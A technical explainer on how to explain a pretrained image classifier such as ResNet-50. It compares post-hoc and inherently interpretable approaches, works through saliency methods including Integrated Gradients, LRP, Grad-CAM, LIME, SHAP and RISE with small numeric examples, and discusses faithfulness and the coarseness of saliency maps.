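# Explaining a pretrained image classifier: post-hoc methods, inherently interpretable models and the coarseness of saliency maps

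## The pretrained classifier and the two ways to explain it

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label from a fixed list, usually with a probability for every label on it. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which perform a long series of arithmetic operations on the picture. The constants in that arithmetic, called weights or parameters, are learned from labelled pictures rather than set by a programmer. A pretrained classifier has already been trained, so a user can download its weights and run it. The *resnet50* page in the documentation of PyTorch, a popular neural-network library, describes one such classifier. Its file is 97.8 megabytes and contains 25,557,032 parameters. Its 1,000 labels include tench, goldfish and great white shark. Two sets of weights are available. With the newer set, the network ranks the correct label first for 80.858%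 of the pictures in a standard test, compared with 76.13% for the older set.

If the network labels a photograph "goldfish", nobody can find out why by reading the 25 million numbers in the file. Researchers have two ways to explain the label. They can leave the network unchanged and run a separate procedure on it, which gives a post-hoc explanation. Or they can build or rebuild the network so that the steps of its own computation are the explanation, which makes it an inherently interpretable model. Both approaches depend on how the network computes the label from the pixels.

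### From pixels to a label

He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, described ResNet-50 as one of five networks with the same basic design, ranging from 18 to 152 layers. People also use it on images very different from everyday photographs. For example, *Identification of Star Clusters in M31 from PAndAS Images* (2025) compares four networks on pictures of the Andromeda galaxy and adopts ResNet-50 as the best overall.

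Before the network runs, the software shrinks the photograph, cuts a square of 224 by 224 pixels from the centre and rescales the colour values. The network receives 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel in the square. Anything outside the square cannot have influenced the label.

The backbone comes next. It contains nearly all of the layers and consists mostly of convolutions. A convolution slides a small filter over its input and computes a weighted sum at each position, which is high where the input matches the filter's pattern. The grid shrinks over five stages from 112 cells on a side to 56, 28, 14 and finally 7, while the number of channels (one grid of responses per pattern) grows from 64 to 2,048. The resulting 7 by 7 grid with 2,048 channels is called the feature map. Each cell lines up with a 32 by 32 pixel square in the picture, but its values depend on a wider area because every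 layer of filters mixes in neighbouring cells.

Two short steps turn the feature map into scores. Write $Z[h,w,k]$ for the value of channel $k$ in the cell at row $h$ and column $w$. The network averages each channel over the 49 cells, and the linear head then takes a weighted sum of the averages for each class $c$:

$$v_k=\frac{1}{49}\sum_{h,w}Z[h,w,k],\qquad s_c=b_c+\sum_k A[c,k]\,v_k$$

Here $A[c,k]$ is the weight that connects channel $k$ to class $c$, and $b_c$ is a constant for the class. The score $s_c$ is the logit. The softmax function converts the 1,000 logits into probabilities that add up to one:

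$$p_c=\frac{e^{s_c}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

With only three classes and logits of 5, 3 and 0, the probabilities would be about 88%, 12% and 0.6%. Adding 10 to all three logits would leave these probabilities unchanged, since softmax depends only on the differences between logits. A class can therefore gain probability just because another class's logit fell, so anyone explaining a prediction has to specify whether they are explaining the logit or the probability.

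The head has a convenient property. Averaging and weighted sums are both linear, so the logit can be written out as one long sum:

$$s_c=b_c+\sum_{h,w}\sum_k\frac{A[c,k]\,Z[h,w,k]}{49}$$

That is 49 × 2,048 = 100,352 products, one for each pair of location and channel. Anyone with the weights can print them all, so the last steps of the network are transparent. How the backbone arrived at the values in $Z$ remains unclear, and so does what each channel responds to, since nobody assigned the channels a meaning during training.

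ResNet-50, DenseNet and ConvNeXt are convolutional networks, which build their feature maps by sliding filters over the image. A vision transformer instead cuts the image into patches and, at each layer, updates every patch with a weighted mix of information from the others. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, pairs an image network with a text network, trained together on pictures and their captions. It classifies a picture by finding the written label whose vector lies closest to the picture's. VGG-19, an older convolutional network that He and colleagues used for comparison, ends in three fully connected layers rather than an average and a single linear layer, so its logits do not split into places and channels as ResNet-50's do.

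### The pictures

Four datasets recur in research on explaining classifiers. The downloaded classifier's 1,000 categories come from ImageNet. He and colleagues trained on 1.28 million ImageNet images and evaluated on 50,000 more, and a separate server scored their results on another 100,000 test images. ImageNet's categories range from fish to household objects, so many are easy to tell apart.

The other three are fine-grained, meaning all the classes belong to one kind of thing and differ in details. *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, by Wah, Branson and colleagues, describes 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Even expert bird watchers can hardly tell some of these species apart by eye, including many sparrows. Crowd workers marked the positions of 15 body parts in each image and filled in 312 yes-or-no attributes, such as whether the belly has a given colour. These labels are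 a large part of the appeal of the dataset, usually called CUB-200-2011, because researchers can use them to check whether a highlighted patch is the beak.

Stanford Cars contains 16,185 images, 8,144 for training and 8,041 for testing. *Collecting a Large-Scale Dataset of Fine-Grained Cars* reports 197 classes, but the version that TensorFlow distributes has 196, typically one for each make, model and year. Stanford Dogs, described in *Novel Dataset for Fine-Grained Image Categorization*, has 20,580 images of 120 breeds, with 100 images of each breed for training and the rest for testing.

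A backbone pretrained on ImageNet may already have been trained on some of the bird and dog images in the test sets, which would inflate its accuracy on them. Khosla and colleagues took their dog pictures from ImageNet, and Caltech, which hosts the bird dataset, warns that the dataset's images overlap with ImageNet too.

### Explaining afterwards or by design

One simple post-hoc method is to cover part of the photograph with a grey square, run the network again, record how far the score for "goldfish" drops, and repeat this for every other part. Colouring each part by its drop produces a saliency map, a heatmap of how important each part is to one output. The process doesn't change the network. Grad-CAM, probably the best-known method for making saliency maps, calculates importance from the feature map and from gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes inside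 the network.

A lender's points table is a simple example of an inherently interpretable model. It gives applicants points for income and for years at the same address, and anyone above a threshold gets a loan. Explaining the decision doesn't require a second procedure, because the lender makes it by adding up the points. ProtoPNet, which Chaofan Chen and colleagues introduced in 2019, applies this idea to images. It compares patches of a new picture with prototypes, which are stored patches from training pictures, and adds up the similarities to score each class.

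The review *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) separates intrinsic approaches, which concern a model's design, from post-hoc analysis of a model that already exists. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction in a quite different field, for software that reads tissue slides. The two reviews define "explainability" differently, however. For Gambhir and colleagues, it means that a model can be connected to existing scientific knowledge. For Innani and colleagues, it means that faithful and suitable evidence comes with the model's output. A heatmap could meet one definition and not the other, so readers learn little from the word "explainable" alone in a paper's title.

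In practice the choice often comes down to what the user has access to and is allowed to change.

| Approach | Needs the weights? | Needs training images? | Retraining | Predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covering parts of the image | No | No | None | Unchanged |
| Grad-CAM | Yes | No | None | Unchanged |
| New interpretable head on the old backbone | Yes | Yes | Head only | Can change |
| ProtoPNet | Only as a starting point | Yes | Backbone and head | Can change |

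Methods like the grey square work even on a vendor's product whose internals are hidden, as Innani and colleagues point out. But they take a lot of computing time. Those that average over many random masks can need thousands of runs for a single tissue slide. Some post-hoc methods do need training images. For example, EPIC must search a collection of images to find prototypes for an already trained network.

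"Can change" in the last column includes improvement as well as decline. *EPIC* (Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues, 2026) presents its method as a bridge between the two approaches, and an earlier version of the paper lists accuracies for several interpretable models. On cropped bird pictures, an ordinary ResNet-34 reaches 82.4%. ProtoPNet on the same backbone reaches 79.2%, and a later variant, ST-ProtoPNet, reaches 83.5%. On cars, both score below the ordinary network's 92.6%, with ProtoPNet at 86.1% and ST-ProtoPNet at 91.4%.

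Two equally accurate networks can misclassify different images, so they are not interchangeable. An inherently interpretable replacement's explanations apply only to its own decisions, so someone who has to account for a decision the old network made still needs a post-hoc method.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and coarseness

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it accurately describes what the model computes, and plausible if it makes sense to the person reading it. An explanation can easily be one without the other, because the model may have learned to use something that no sensible person would.

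Innani and colleagues make a similar distinction under other names. In their terms, an explanation has "causal validity" if changing the highlighted region changes the prediction, and "causability" if it helps a pathologist towards a clinically meaningful understanding. They judge causability partly by whether experts agree with the explanation. One of their examples of low causability is a heatmap that highlights the edge of the slide. But if the classifier really does rely on the edge, perhaps because one hospital cut its samples differently and also sent in more of the cancers, that heatmap is faithful and exposes a serious fault. A heatmap over the tumour would satisfy the pathologist and hide the fault. Expert approval is therefore weak evidence of faithfulness. Covering the highlighted region and checking whether the score changes gives better evidence, but the score may change only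 because a blanked-out square looks unlike any tissue the model was trained on.

Coarseness, by contrast, concerns how much of the model's reasoning an explanation omits, and an explanation can be coarse without containing anything false. For example, the long sum for one class's logit contains 100,352 products, 2,048 for each cell. Adding up the products within each cell gives a 7-by-7 map whose 49 values, together with the constant $b_c$, add up to the logit exactly. This map is an entirely faithful account of how the head used the feature map, but it is coarse in two ways.

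The map is spatially coarse because each value covers a square of 32 by 32 pixels, which may contain a bird's whole head. Enlarging the grid to cover the photograph produces soft blobs but adds no information to the 49 values. The map is also explanatorily coarse because each value adds 2,048 channels into one number, so it doesn't show which patterns the network responded to, or whether some counted against the class but were outweighed by others.

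A sharper map solves only the spatial problem. Khosla and colleagues note that basset hounds and bloodhounds have very similar faces but differ markedly in colour, while the Japanese spaniel and the papillon have similar colouring but different faces. Even a pixel-accurate heatmap that highlights a basset hound's head cannot show whether the shape of the head or the colour of its fur produced the label, and telling these breeds apart depends on that distinction.

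Detail does not guarantee truth either. A caption reading "long ears, short legs, brown and white coat" has little explanatory coarseness, but a program could attach it to every image of a basset hound without using the classifier.

### The claimed trade-off

Borycki and colleagues write that post-hoc methods work with many network architectures, but that their saliency maps "typically offer a coarse understanding of the model's decision-making process". They consider inherently interpretable models more informative because these embed the explanation in the prediction. But such models need special architectures and training procedures, and can't be added to a system already in use. The prototype-based ones, according to the paper, perform well only on specific datasets.

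This view of the field is common, but it comes from people proposing a new method to fill the gap they describe, so each part of it is worth checking.

Researchers use "coarse" in different senses. Innani and colleagues are referring to spatial detail when they call Grad-CAM maps coarse and contrast them with fine-grained methods such as LRP (layer-wise relevance propagation), which passes the score back through the network to individual pixels. Borycki and colleagues criticize Grad-CAM and LRP together. They call both kinds of map diffuse, but their main complaint is that neither identifies the textures, shapes and parts behind a decision. This is a form of explanatory coarseness that better resolution would not fix.

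Post-hoc methods also differ in which classifiers they can explain. The grey-square method works on any classifier that accepts a picture and returns a score, whereas Grad-CAM needs access to the network's internals. EPIC, also post-hoc, is restricted to networks that end in a pooling layer and a single-layer head, which rules out an unmodified VGG-19.

A self-explaining model can also give a coarse explanation. If it compares a picture with hundreds of prototypes but shows the user only five, the explanation leaves out the other comparisons that went into the score. The choice between the two approaches matters most where a wrong label does harm. For those cases, Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, has argued that people should stop explaining black boxes and use interpretable models instead.

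## Computing a saliency map for a fixed network

Rudin's advice doesn't help explain labels that a network has already assigned. For those, people usually start with a saliency map. Every saliency method takes a trained network, an image and a class, and produces an attribution for each pixel or region. The user can choose a class other than the predicted one, such as "tench" for a photograph that the network labelled "goldfish".

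Some saliency methods differentiate the class score, some pass it back through the layers, some use the final feature map, and some alter the image and run the network again. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every method makes assumptions. Each must define what a pixel's importance is measured against, and a different definition gives a different saliency map.

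### The plain gradient

In a linear classifier, the score is a weighted sum of the pixel values, so the size of a pixel's weight shows how much it matters. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, carried this idea over to deep networks. A deep network isn't linear, but a linear function approximates it close to a given picture $x_0$:

$$s_c(x)\approx w^\top x+b,\qquad w=\left.\frac{\partial s_c}{\partial x}\right|_{x_0}$$

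The vector $w$ is the gradient. For each colour value of each pixel, it holds the rate at which the logit changes when that value changes slightly. Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest absolute value among a pixel's three colours:

$$M_{ij}=\max_{r}\,|w_{ij,r}|$$

Computing the map takes one forward pass and one backward pass, which applies the chain rule from the logit back to the pixels. Training uses the same operation, so every neural-network library has it.

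Bright pixels on this map are those where a small change would move the score the most. The map therefore shows how sensitive the score is to each pixel, which can differ a lot from how much each pixel contributes to the score. A common variant, Input×Gradient, multiplies each derivative by the pixel's value, just as a feature's contribution in a linear model is its coefficient multiplied by its input.

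Both versions fail where the score has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives an example with one input, $f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU is the step in most networks that replaces negative numbers with zero. This function rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and is flat from there on. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, so both versions give $x$ no credit, even though $x$ alone raised the output from 0 to 1.

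### Integrated Gradients

The remedy that Sundararajan and colleagues propose is to collect gradients along a path instead of at one point. The user picks a baseline picture $x'$, usually all black, and blends it step by step into the real picture $x$. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient over all the blends and multiplies by the total change in each input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F(x'+\alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

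In the tiny example with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The integral is therefore 1/2, and the attribution is 2 × 1/2 = 1, which equals the rise in the output.

The exact attributions always add up to $F(x)-F(x')$, a property called completeness. If the black picture scores close to zero, they add up to nearly the whole score. Software approximates the integral with a finite number of steps, and completeness provides a way to check the result. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5%, and they advise adding steps if it is off. A map can therefore take up to 300 times as much computation as a plain gradient.

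The attributions can be positive or negative. "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" shows positive values in green and negative values in red on a photograph of a retina, for a network that grades diabetic eye disease. The edges of the lesions are positive and their interiors negative, which the paper takes as a sign that the network relies on the boundary.

The choice of baseline has a large effect on the saliency map. Any pixel that matches the baseline gets an attribution of zero, because the factor $x_i-x'_i$ is zero. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) lists this among the method's disadvantages. With a black baseline, a crow's plumage is nearly invisible on the map, however much the network depends on it. A baseline of uniform random noise avoids the problem, but each draw gives a somewhat different map.

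A low score alone doesn't make an image a good baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that someone could imperceptibly alter a photograph of a microscope until its score for "elephant" was zero. If that photograph were the baseline, it would leave traces of the microscope in the map. The researchers want a baseline with no signal. The SmoothTaylor paper raises the possibility that no single baseline suits every picture.

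The straight path is also a choice, since methods that follow other paths satisfy completeness too, as *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) restates. The original argument for the straight line was that no other single path guarantees equal credit to two inputs with interchangeable roles. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they supply other sets of axioms that uniquely identify the method. These axioms concern the formula for a given baseline, so they don't help choose one.

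### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, divide the score itself instead of differentiating it. The output neuron starts with a relevance equal to its score. Each neuron $k$ then passes its relevance down to the neurons that fed it, in proportion to what they contributed:

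$$R_{i\leftarrow k}=R_k\,\frac{a_iw_{ik}}{\sum_h a_hw_{hk}},\qquad R_i=\sum_k R_{i\leftarrow k}$$

Here $a_i$ is the output of neuron $i$ and $w_{ik}$ is the weight between neurons $i$ and $k$. Suppose a neuron with a relevance of 2 received +3 from one input and −1 from another. The inputs get relevances of 3 and −1, which add up to 2. Repeating this step at every layer gives each pixel a relevance, which is positive if the pixel counted for the class and negative if it counted against it. The pixel relevances add up to the score, and the procedure takes one forward pass and one backward sweep.

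The basic rule fails when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, because it then divides by almost zero. One fix, the ε-rule, moves the denominator further from zero by a constant ε. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) sets ε to 0.001. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* sets it to 1 in the last layer of networks that classify tissue. With ε = 1, the two inputs in the example would get 2 and −0.67, and a third of the relevance would disappear.

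The γ-rule instead gives extra weight to positive contributions. With γ = 1, the example gives 2.4 and −0.4, so the total stays the same but the evidence against the class shrinks. Many users mix rules. For example, *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) applies the ε-rule near the output, the γ-rule in the middle layers and a third rule near the pixels. Constants inside the network can also change the total relevance from layer to layer; *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) shows that it stays the same when there are none. *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) says the main issue with the modified versions is the need to tune and mix rules for each dataset.

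LRP is therefore a family of methods. Bach and colleagues intended this and defined LRP by constraints that many different algorithms can satisfy, so "we used LRP" does not fully describe how a map was computed.

Sundararajan and colleagues have a more basic objection. They construct two networks that give the same output for every input but are wired differently, and LRP gives them different attributions. This is a fault if the explanation is meant to show how the output depends on the pixels, because that dependence is the same in both networks. It need not be a fault if the user wants to know how a particular network arrived at its output, since the wiring is part of the answer.

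### CAM and Grad-CAM, worked by hand

Class activation mapping, or CAM, leaves the pixels alone and works on the final feature map. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, add up the linear head's products within each cell, which gives the 7 by 7 map described earlier, but without dividing by the number of cells:

$$M_c[h,w]=\sum_k A[c,k]\,Z[h,w,k]$$

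Suppose a feature map has 2 by 2 cells and two channels, one that responds to stripes and one that responds to yellow. The class score gives stripes a weight of 1 and yellow a weight of 2, with no constant term.

| Cell | Stripes | Yellow | CAM | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Top right | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.75 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
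| Sum | 5 | 2 | 9 | 2.25 |

The network computes the logit from the averages, which are 5/4 for stripes and 2/4 for yellow, so the logit is 1 × 1.25 + 2 × 0.5 = 2.25. The CAM values add up to 9, the logit times the number of cells. Zhou and colleagues avoid the extra factor by writing the pooling step as a plain sum.

Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, replaces the head's weights with averaged gradients. For a grid of $N$ cells:

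$$\alpha_k^c=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{h,w}\frac{\partial s_c}{\partial Z[h,w,k]},\qquad L_c[h,w]=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\alpha_k^c\,Z[h,w,k]\Big)$$

In the example, adding 1 to any stripes cell raises both the average and the logit by 1/4. Adding 1 to any yellow cell raises the logit by 2/4. All the cells in a channel have the same gradient, so the average equals that gradient and the weights are $\alpha$ = (0.25, 0.5). The resulting map is 1, 0.75, 0 and 0.5. This is the CAM divided by four, and its values add up to the logit.

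On ResNet-50 the divisor is 49. Dividing by it doesn't visibly change the map, because plotting software normally rescales each map to fill its colour scale. This rescaling also means that equally bright spots on two maps can represent very different amounts of evidence.

Because of the final ReLU, the values in a Grad-CAM map may not add up to the logit. If the class had a weight of −2 for yellow, the CAM would be 4, −1, 0 and −2, and the logit 0.25. Grad-CAM would show 1, 0, 0 and 0, which adds up to four times the logit, because the ReLU would remove the evidence against the class. Selvaraju and colleagues chose the ReLU because they wanted only the regions that support the class. When they used the maps to draw boxes around objects, removing the ReLU raised the error from 59.65% to 74.98%.

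Grad-CAM is preferable to CAM because it works on more networks. CAM needs a network that ends in global average pooling and a linear layer, as ResNet-50 does. To use it on VGG, Zhou and colleagues had to remove the fully connected layers and retrain the network, which raised its classification error from 31.2% to 33.4%. Grad-CAM runs on the original VGG with one forward pass and part of a backward pass. But in VGG the gradients within a channel differ from cell to cell. Grad-CAM averages them, which discards those differences, so the values in its map need not add up to the class score.

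Several later methods change one step of the procedure. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the enlarged map by a pixel-level gradient map to recover fine detail. Score-CAM masks the picture with each channel in turn and weights the channel by the masked picture's class score, so it needs no gradients. On ResNet-50 this takes about 2,048 extra runs of the network, one per channel.

### Covering parts of the picture

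Occlusion, which covers part of the picture with a grey square, is the oldest method that only alters the picture. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) used it to find the parts of a scene that matter for classification. The size of the square affects both the detail of the map and the number of times the network must run. On a 224×224-pixel picture, a 32-pixel square moved without overlap takes 49 runs, while a square centred on every pixel in turn takes 50,176. Selvaraju and colleagues tried sizes from 10 to 90 pixels and found 35 a good compromise between sharpness and smoothness.

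Occlusion removes one part of the image at a time, so it can miss parts when any one of them is enough to support the classification. In a photograph with two goldfish, covering just one may hardly lower the score. LIME, SHAP and RISE address this by removing many parts at once, in different combinations.

LIME, which Marco Túlio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced in 2016, first divides the picture into segments of similar colour. It then switches random sets of segments off, records the network's score $f$ each time, and fits a linear model to the results:

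$$\min_{\beta}\;\sum_{z}\pi(z)\,\Big(f(x_z)-\beta_0-\sum_j\beta_jz_j\Big)^2$$

Here $z_j$ is 1 if segment $j$ is visible and 0 if not, $x_z$ is the altered copy of the picture, and $\pi(z)$ gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. The coefficient $\beta_j$ is the attribution of segment $j$. Sundararajan and colleagues object that the altered copies may all lie where the score barely changes, so LIME misses features that matter. They also note that LIME takes a lot of computation when every pixel is a separate feature, which is why users work with segments. The segmentation then limits the map's detail.

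SHAP borrows the Shapley value from game theory, where it divides a group's winnings among its members. A segment's attribution is the change in the score when it joins the visible segments, averaged over all the orders in which the segments could appear:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

$N$ is the set of all $d$ segments, and $v(S)$ is the score when only the segments in $S$ are visible. The attributions add up to the score of the full picture minus the score with everything hidden. Calculating them exactly for 20 segments takes about a million runs, one for each of the $2^{20}$ combinations of visible segments. KernelSHAP estimates the same values from a sample of these combinations, using a weighted linear fit much like LIME's.

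The formula does not specify what $v(S)$ should be when some segments are missing. According to Sarpong and Commey, this is often the most consequential choice in the method. The software can fill the gaps with a fixed colour, with pieces of other pictures, or with content that plausibly fits the visible parts. The last option keeps the pictures realistic but requires a good model of what pictures look like. Using pieces of other pictures gives the same answer as the last option only if the segments are statistically independent, which neighbouring parts of a photograph are not.

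SHAP and Integrated Gradients can disagree even when they use the same baseline and both sets of attributions add up to the full change in score. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated Gradients assigns all the credit to the first input because it is the smaller one along the whole path. The Shapley value assigns 1/2 to each input because the output stays at zero until both have changed from their baseline values. They concede that preferring one result to the other is "somewhat subjective".

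RISE skips the segments. As *Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes the procedure, the software draws a small random grid of visible and hidden cells, enlarges it to the size of the picture, which blurs its edges, and shifts it at random. It does this many times. A pixel's attribution is roughly the average score over the runs in which that pixel was visible:

$$a_i=\frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[M_i]}\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(x\odot M)\,M_i\big]$$

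$M$ is the random mask, and $\odot$ multiplies it with the picture pixel by pixel. *RISE* (2018) introduced the method as a way to estimate the importance of regions to a black-box model. *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a survey of explanations for object detectors, attributes the maps' smoothness to the soft masks. Because the values are average scores, not differences, a pixel with no influence gets roughly the overall average instead of zero. Zero therefore has no special meaning on a RISE map, and the map's values don't add up to the score.

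| Method | Needs from the network | Computation per map | Values add up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Gradients at the pixels | 1 forward and 1 backward pass | Nothing in particular |
| Integrated Gradients | Gradients at the pixels | 20 to 300 gradients | Score minus baseline score |
| LRP | All weights and activations | 1 forward pass and 1 backward sweep | The score, under some rules |
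| CAM | Last feature map, head weights | 1 forward pass | Logit minus constant, times number of cells |
| Grad-CAM | A feature map and its gradients | 1 forward and part of 1 backward pass | Logit minus constant, for a ResNet's last layer before the ReLU |
| LIME | Scores only | Hundreds or thousands of runs | Nothing exactly |
| SHAP | Scores only | $2^d$ runs, or a sample | Score minus score with all parts hidden |
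| RISE | Scores only | Often thousands of runs | Nothing in particular |

### Vision transformers

Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and the covering methods work on a vision transformer without modification because they treat the network as a function from pixels to a score. For CLIP, the score is the picture's similarity to a written label.

Grad-CAM needs some care with transformers. ViT-B/16, a widely used one, cuts a 224 by 224 pixel image into 196 patches, whose vectors can be arranged as a 14 by 14 feature map. But many transformers classify from an additional vector, the class token, which gathers information from the patches. In these networks, the patch vectors output by the last layer don't affect the logit, so their gradients are zero and the map is blank. The user has to take the feature map from an earlier point, before the class token last gathers information from the patches.

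Transformers also offer a new source of maps. At each layer, attention weights determine how much of each patch's information goes into every other patch. Attention rollout combines these weights over all $L$ layers:

$$\hat A^{(l)}=\tfrac12\big(\bar A^{(l)}+I\big),\qquad R=\hat A^{(L)}\cdots\hat A^{(1)}$$

Here $\bar A^{(l)}$ is the layer's table of attention weights, averaged over the parallel sets that the layer computes, and the identity matrix $I$ represents the connection that carries each vector forward unchanged. The class token's row of $R$ is the map, with one value per patch. Computing it requires only a forward pass, but the formula doesn't include a class score, so an image's map for "goldfish" is identical to its map for "tench".

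Attention is also only part of the computation. Sundararajan and colleagues made this point in 2017 about an older type of text network, in which words could influence the output by routes other than attention. In a transformer, much of the processing takes place in layers between the attention steps, and rollout ignores those layers.

Relevance propagation addresses both problems. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes Transformer Attribution, which Chefer, Gur and Wolf introduced in 2021, as a class-specific method of this kind. It starts from the chosen class's score and propagates relevance back through the whole network. It then weights each attention value by its relevance and its gradient, keeps the positive results and combines the layers much as rollout does. Its drawback is that it needs propagation rules written specifically for the transformer's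 operations.

### The methods in use in 2025 and 2026

Most of the methods in current use are old. In *Towards Visually Explaining Statistical Tests with Applications in Biomedical Imaging*, Javanbakhat, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) call Input×Gradient, Integrated Gradients, LRP and perturbation methods standard tools. They compute their own maps with Grad-CAM's formula, almost unchanged from 2016, but replace the class score with a statistic that measures the difference between two groups of brain scans or retina photographs. They can do this because the formula works for any output that has a gradient.

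Recent comparisons choose from the same set of methods. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2024) evaluates 23 methods, including Integrated Gradients, RISE, five members of the Grad-CAM family, attention rollout and a version of relevance propagation for transformers. Elisha and colleagues test ten methods on four network architectures. Their review also covers newer work, such as maps that contrast two classes and Iterated Integrated Attributions, which integrates over several layers of the network as well as the input. These papers show which methods researchers compare and build on, but not how many engineers in companies or hospitals use each one.

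### Settings that change the picture

Hesse and colleagues list four versions of Integrated Gradients as separate methods, using a zero or a uniform baseline, each with and without absolute values. This is sensible because settings like these can change a map as much as switching methods can.

Grad-CAM can use any convolutional layer. The last one in ResNet-50 gives a 7 by 7 map, and the stage before it gives 14 by 14. The earlier map has smaller blobs, but that stage's channels respond to simpler, more local patterns, and more of the network lies between them and the class score. Selvaraju and colleagues found that maps from progressively earlier layers located the object less and less well. Zhou and colleagues got finer maps by removing layers from GoogLeNet to raise its final grid from 7 by 7 to 14 by 14, adding a new convolutional layer and retraining the network. The error of the boxes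 they drew from the maps fell from 60.09% to 56.40%, but the classification error rose from 31.9% to 35.0%.

Covering methods, like Integrated Gradients, need a baseline, because something has to replace the hidden parts of the image. A black square on a snowy scene introduces a strong edge, and a blurred patch leaves some of the original colour in place. Even a baseline of zero is ambiguous. Zero in the original file is black, but Hesse and colleagues set pixels to zero after the software has rescaled the colours. For ImageNet networks, rescaling normally includes subtracting the average colour, so their zero is a dull grey. With this grey baseline, a crow's black feathers show up on an Integrated Gradients map, and grey rocks fade out.

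Saliency methods differ in whether they keep the sign of each value. Simonyan and colleagues take absolute values, so a pixel that lowers the score looks the same as one that raises it. Grad-CAM sets any negative cell total to zero. LRP maps usually keep the sign, as in the histopathology paper, which prints evidence for the class in red and evidence against it in blue. In the example with a weight of −2 for yellow, a signed map has one red cell and two blue ones, an absolute map has three bright cells, and a Grad-CAM map has one.

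**Logit or probability.** Grad-CAM's authors differentiate the logit, while Sundararajan and colleagues define Integrated Gradients for an output between 0 and 1. The gradient of a probability includes every other class:

$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial x}=p_c\Big(\frac{\partial s_c}{\partial x}-\sum_j p_j\frac{\partial s_j}{\partial x}\Big)$$

Suppose the 2 by 2 example has one rival class, with a weight of 1 for stripes and 0 for yellow. The rival's logit is 1.25, so the original class has a probability of about 73%. Both classes give stripes the same weight, so stripes don't affect the probability. The Grad-CAM map for the probability is 0, 0.098, 0 and 0.098. The top-left cell, the brightest on the logit map, is now zero, and only the two yellow cells are nonzero.

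Both maps are valid. The logit map shows what raised the score of the class, while the probability map shows what separated it from its rival. Elisha and colleagues phrase the two questions as "Why Husky?" and "Why Husky and not Shih-tzu?". To answer the second question, a user can also take the gradient of the difference between the two logits, which gives 0, 0.5, 0 and 0.5 in the example. This works better when the network is very confident, because the gradient of a probability close to 100% is almost zero everywhere.

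## What a saliency map leaves out

Every saliency map assigns one number to each location in the image, which is rarely enough to express a network's reasons for a label. The map can leave out fine spatial detail, what kinds of features the network used, how it combined them, how the label compared with other classes, and what changes would alter the result.

### Fine positions

Each cell of a Grad-CAM map from ResNet-50's last layer covers 32 by 32 pixels, so the eye and beak of a small bird can share a single value. The software then enlarges the map for display, as the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) explains.

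The enlargement typically uses bilinear interpolation, which sets each pixel to a weighted average of the nearest cell values. Suppose one cell has a value of 4 and its right-hand neighbour has 0. Their centres are 32 pixels apart, so the enlarged map falls by 0.125 per pixel between them. It falls at that rate whether the bird's head ends 5 pixels from the first centre or 25, so the soft edge doesn't show where the head ends, even though it looks like a rough outline.

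*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), which traces predictions back to training images, reports that its gradient maps look smoother at deeper layers because the software enlarges them from smaller grids. The maps highlight the same object at each layer, but the deeper ones show only where it is, without its outline.

To make a sharper map, *Poly-CAM* (2022) takes extra values from earlier layers, which have finer grids, and combines them step by step with the enlarged class map from the last layers. Gradient maps already have a value for every pixel, but that doesn't guarantee useful detail. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, compared maps by eye and found that plain gradients and Integrated Gradients mostly highlight object boundaries, while Grad-CAM covers broad regions and doesn't highlight the boundaries.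 Elisha and colleagues call Integrated Gradients maps coarse because the attributions are scattered over regions that don't distinguish one class from another.

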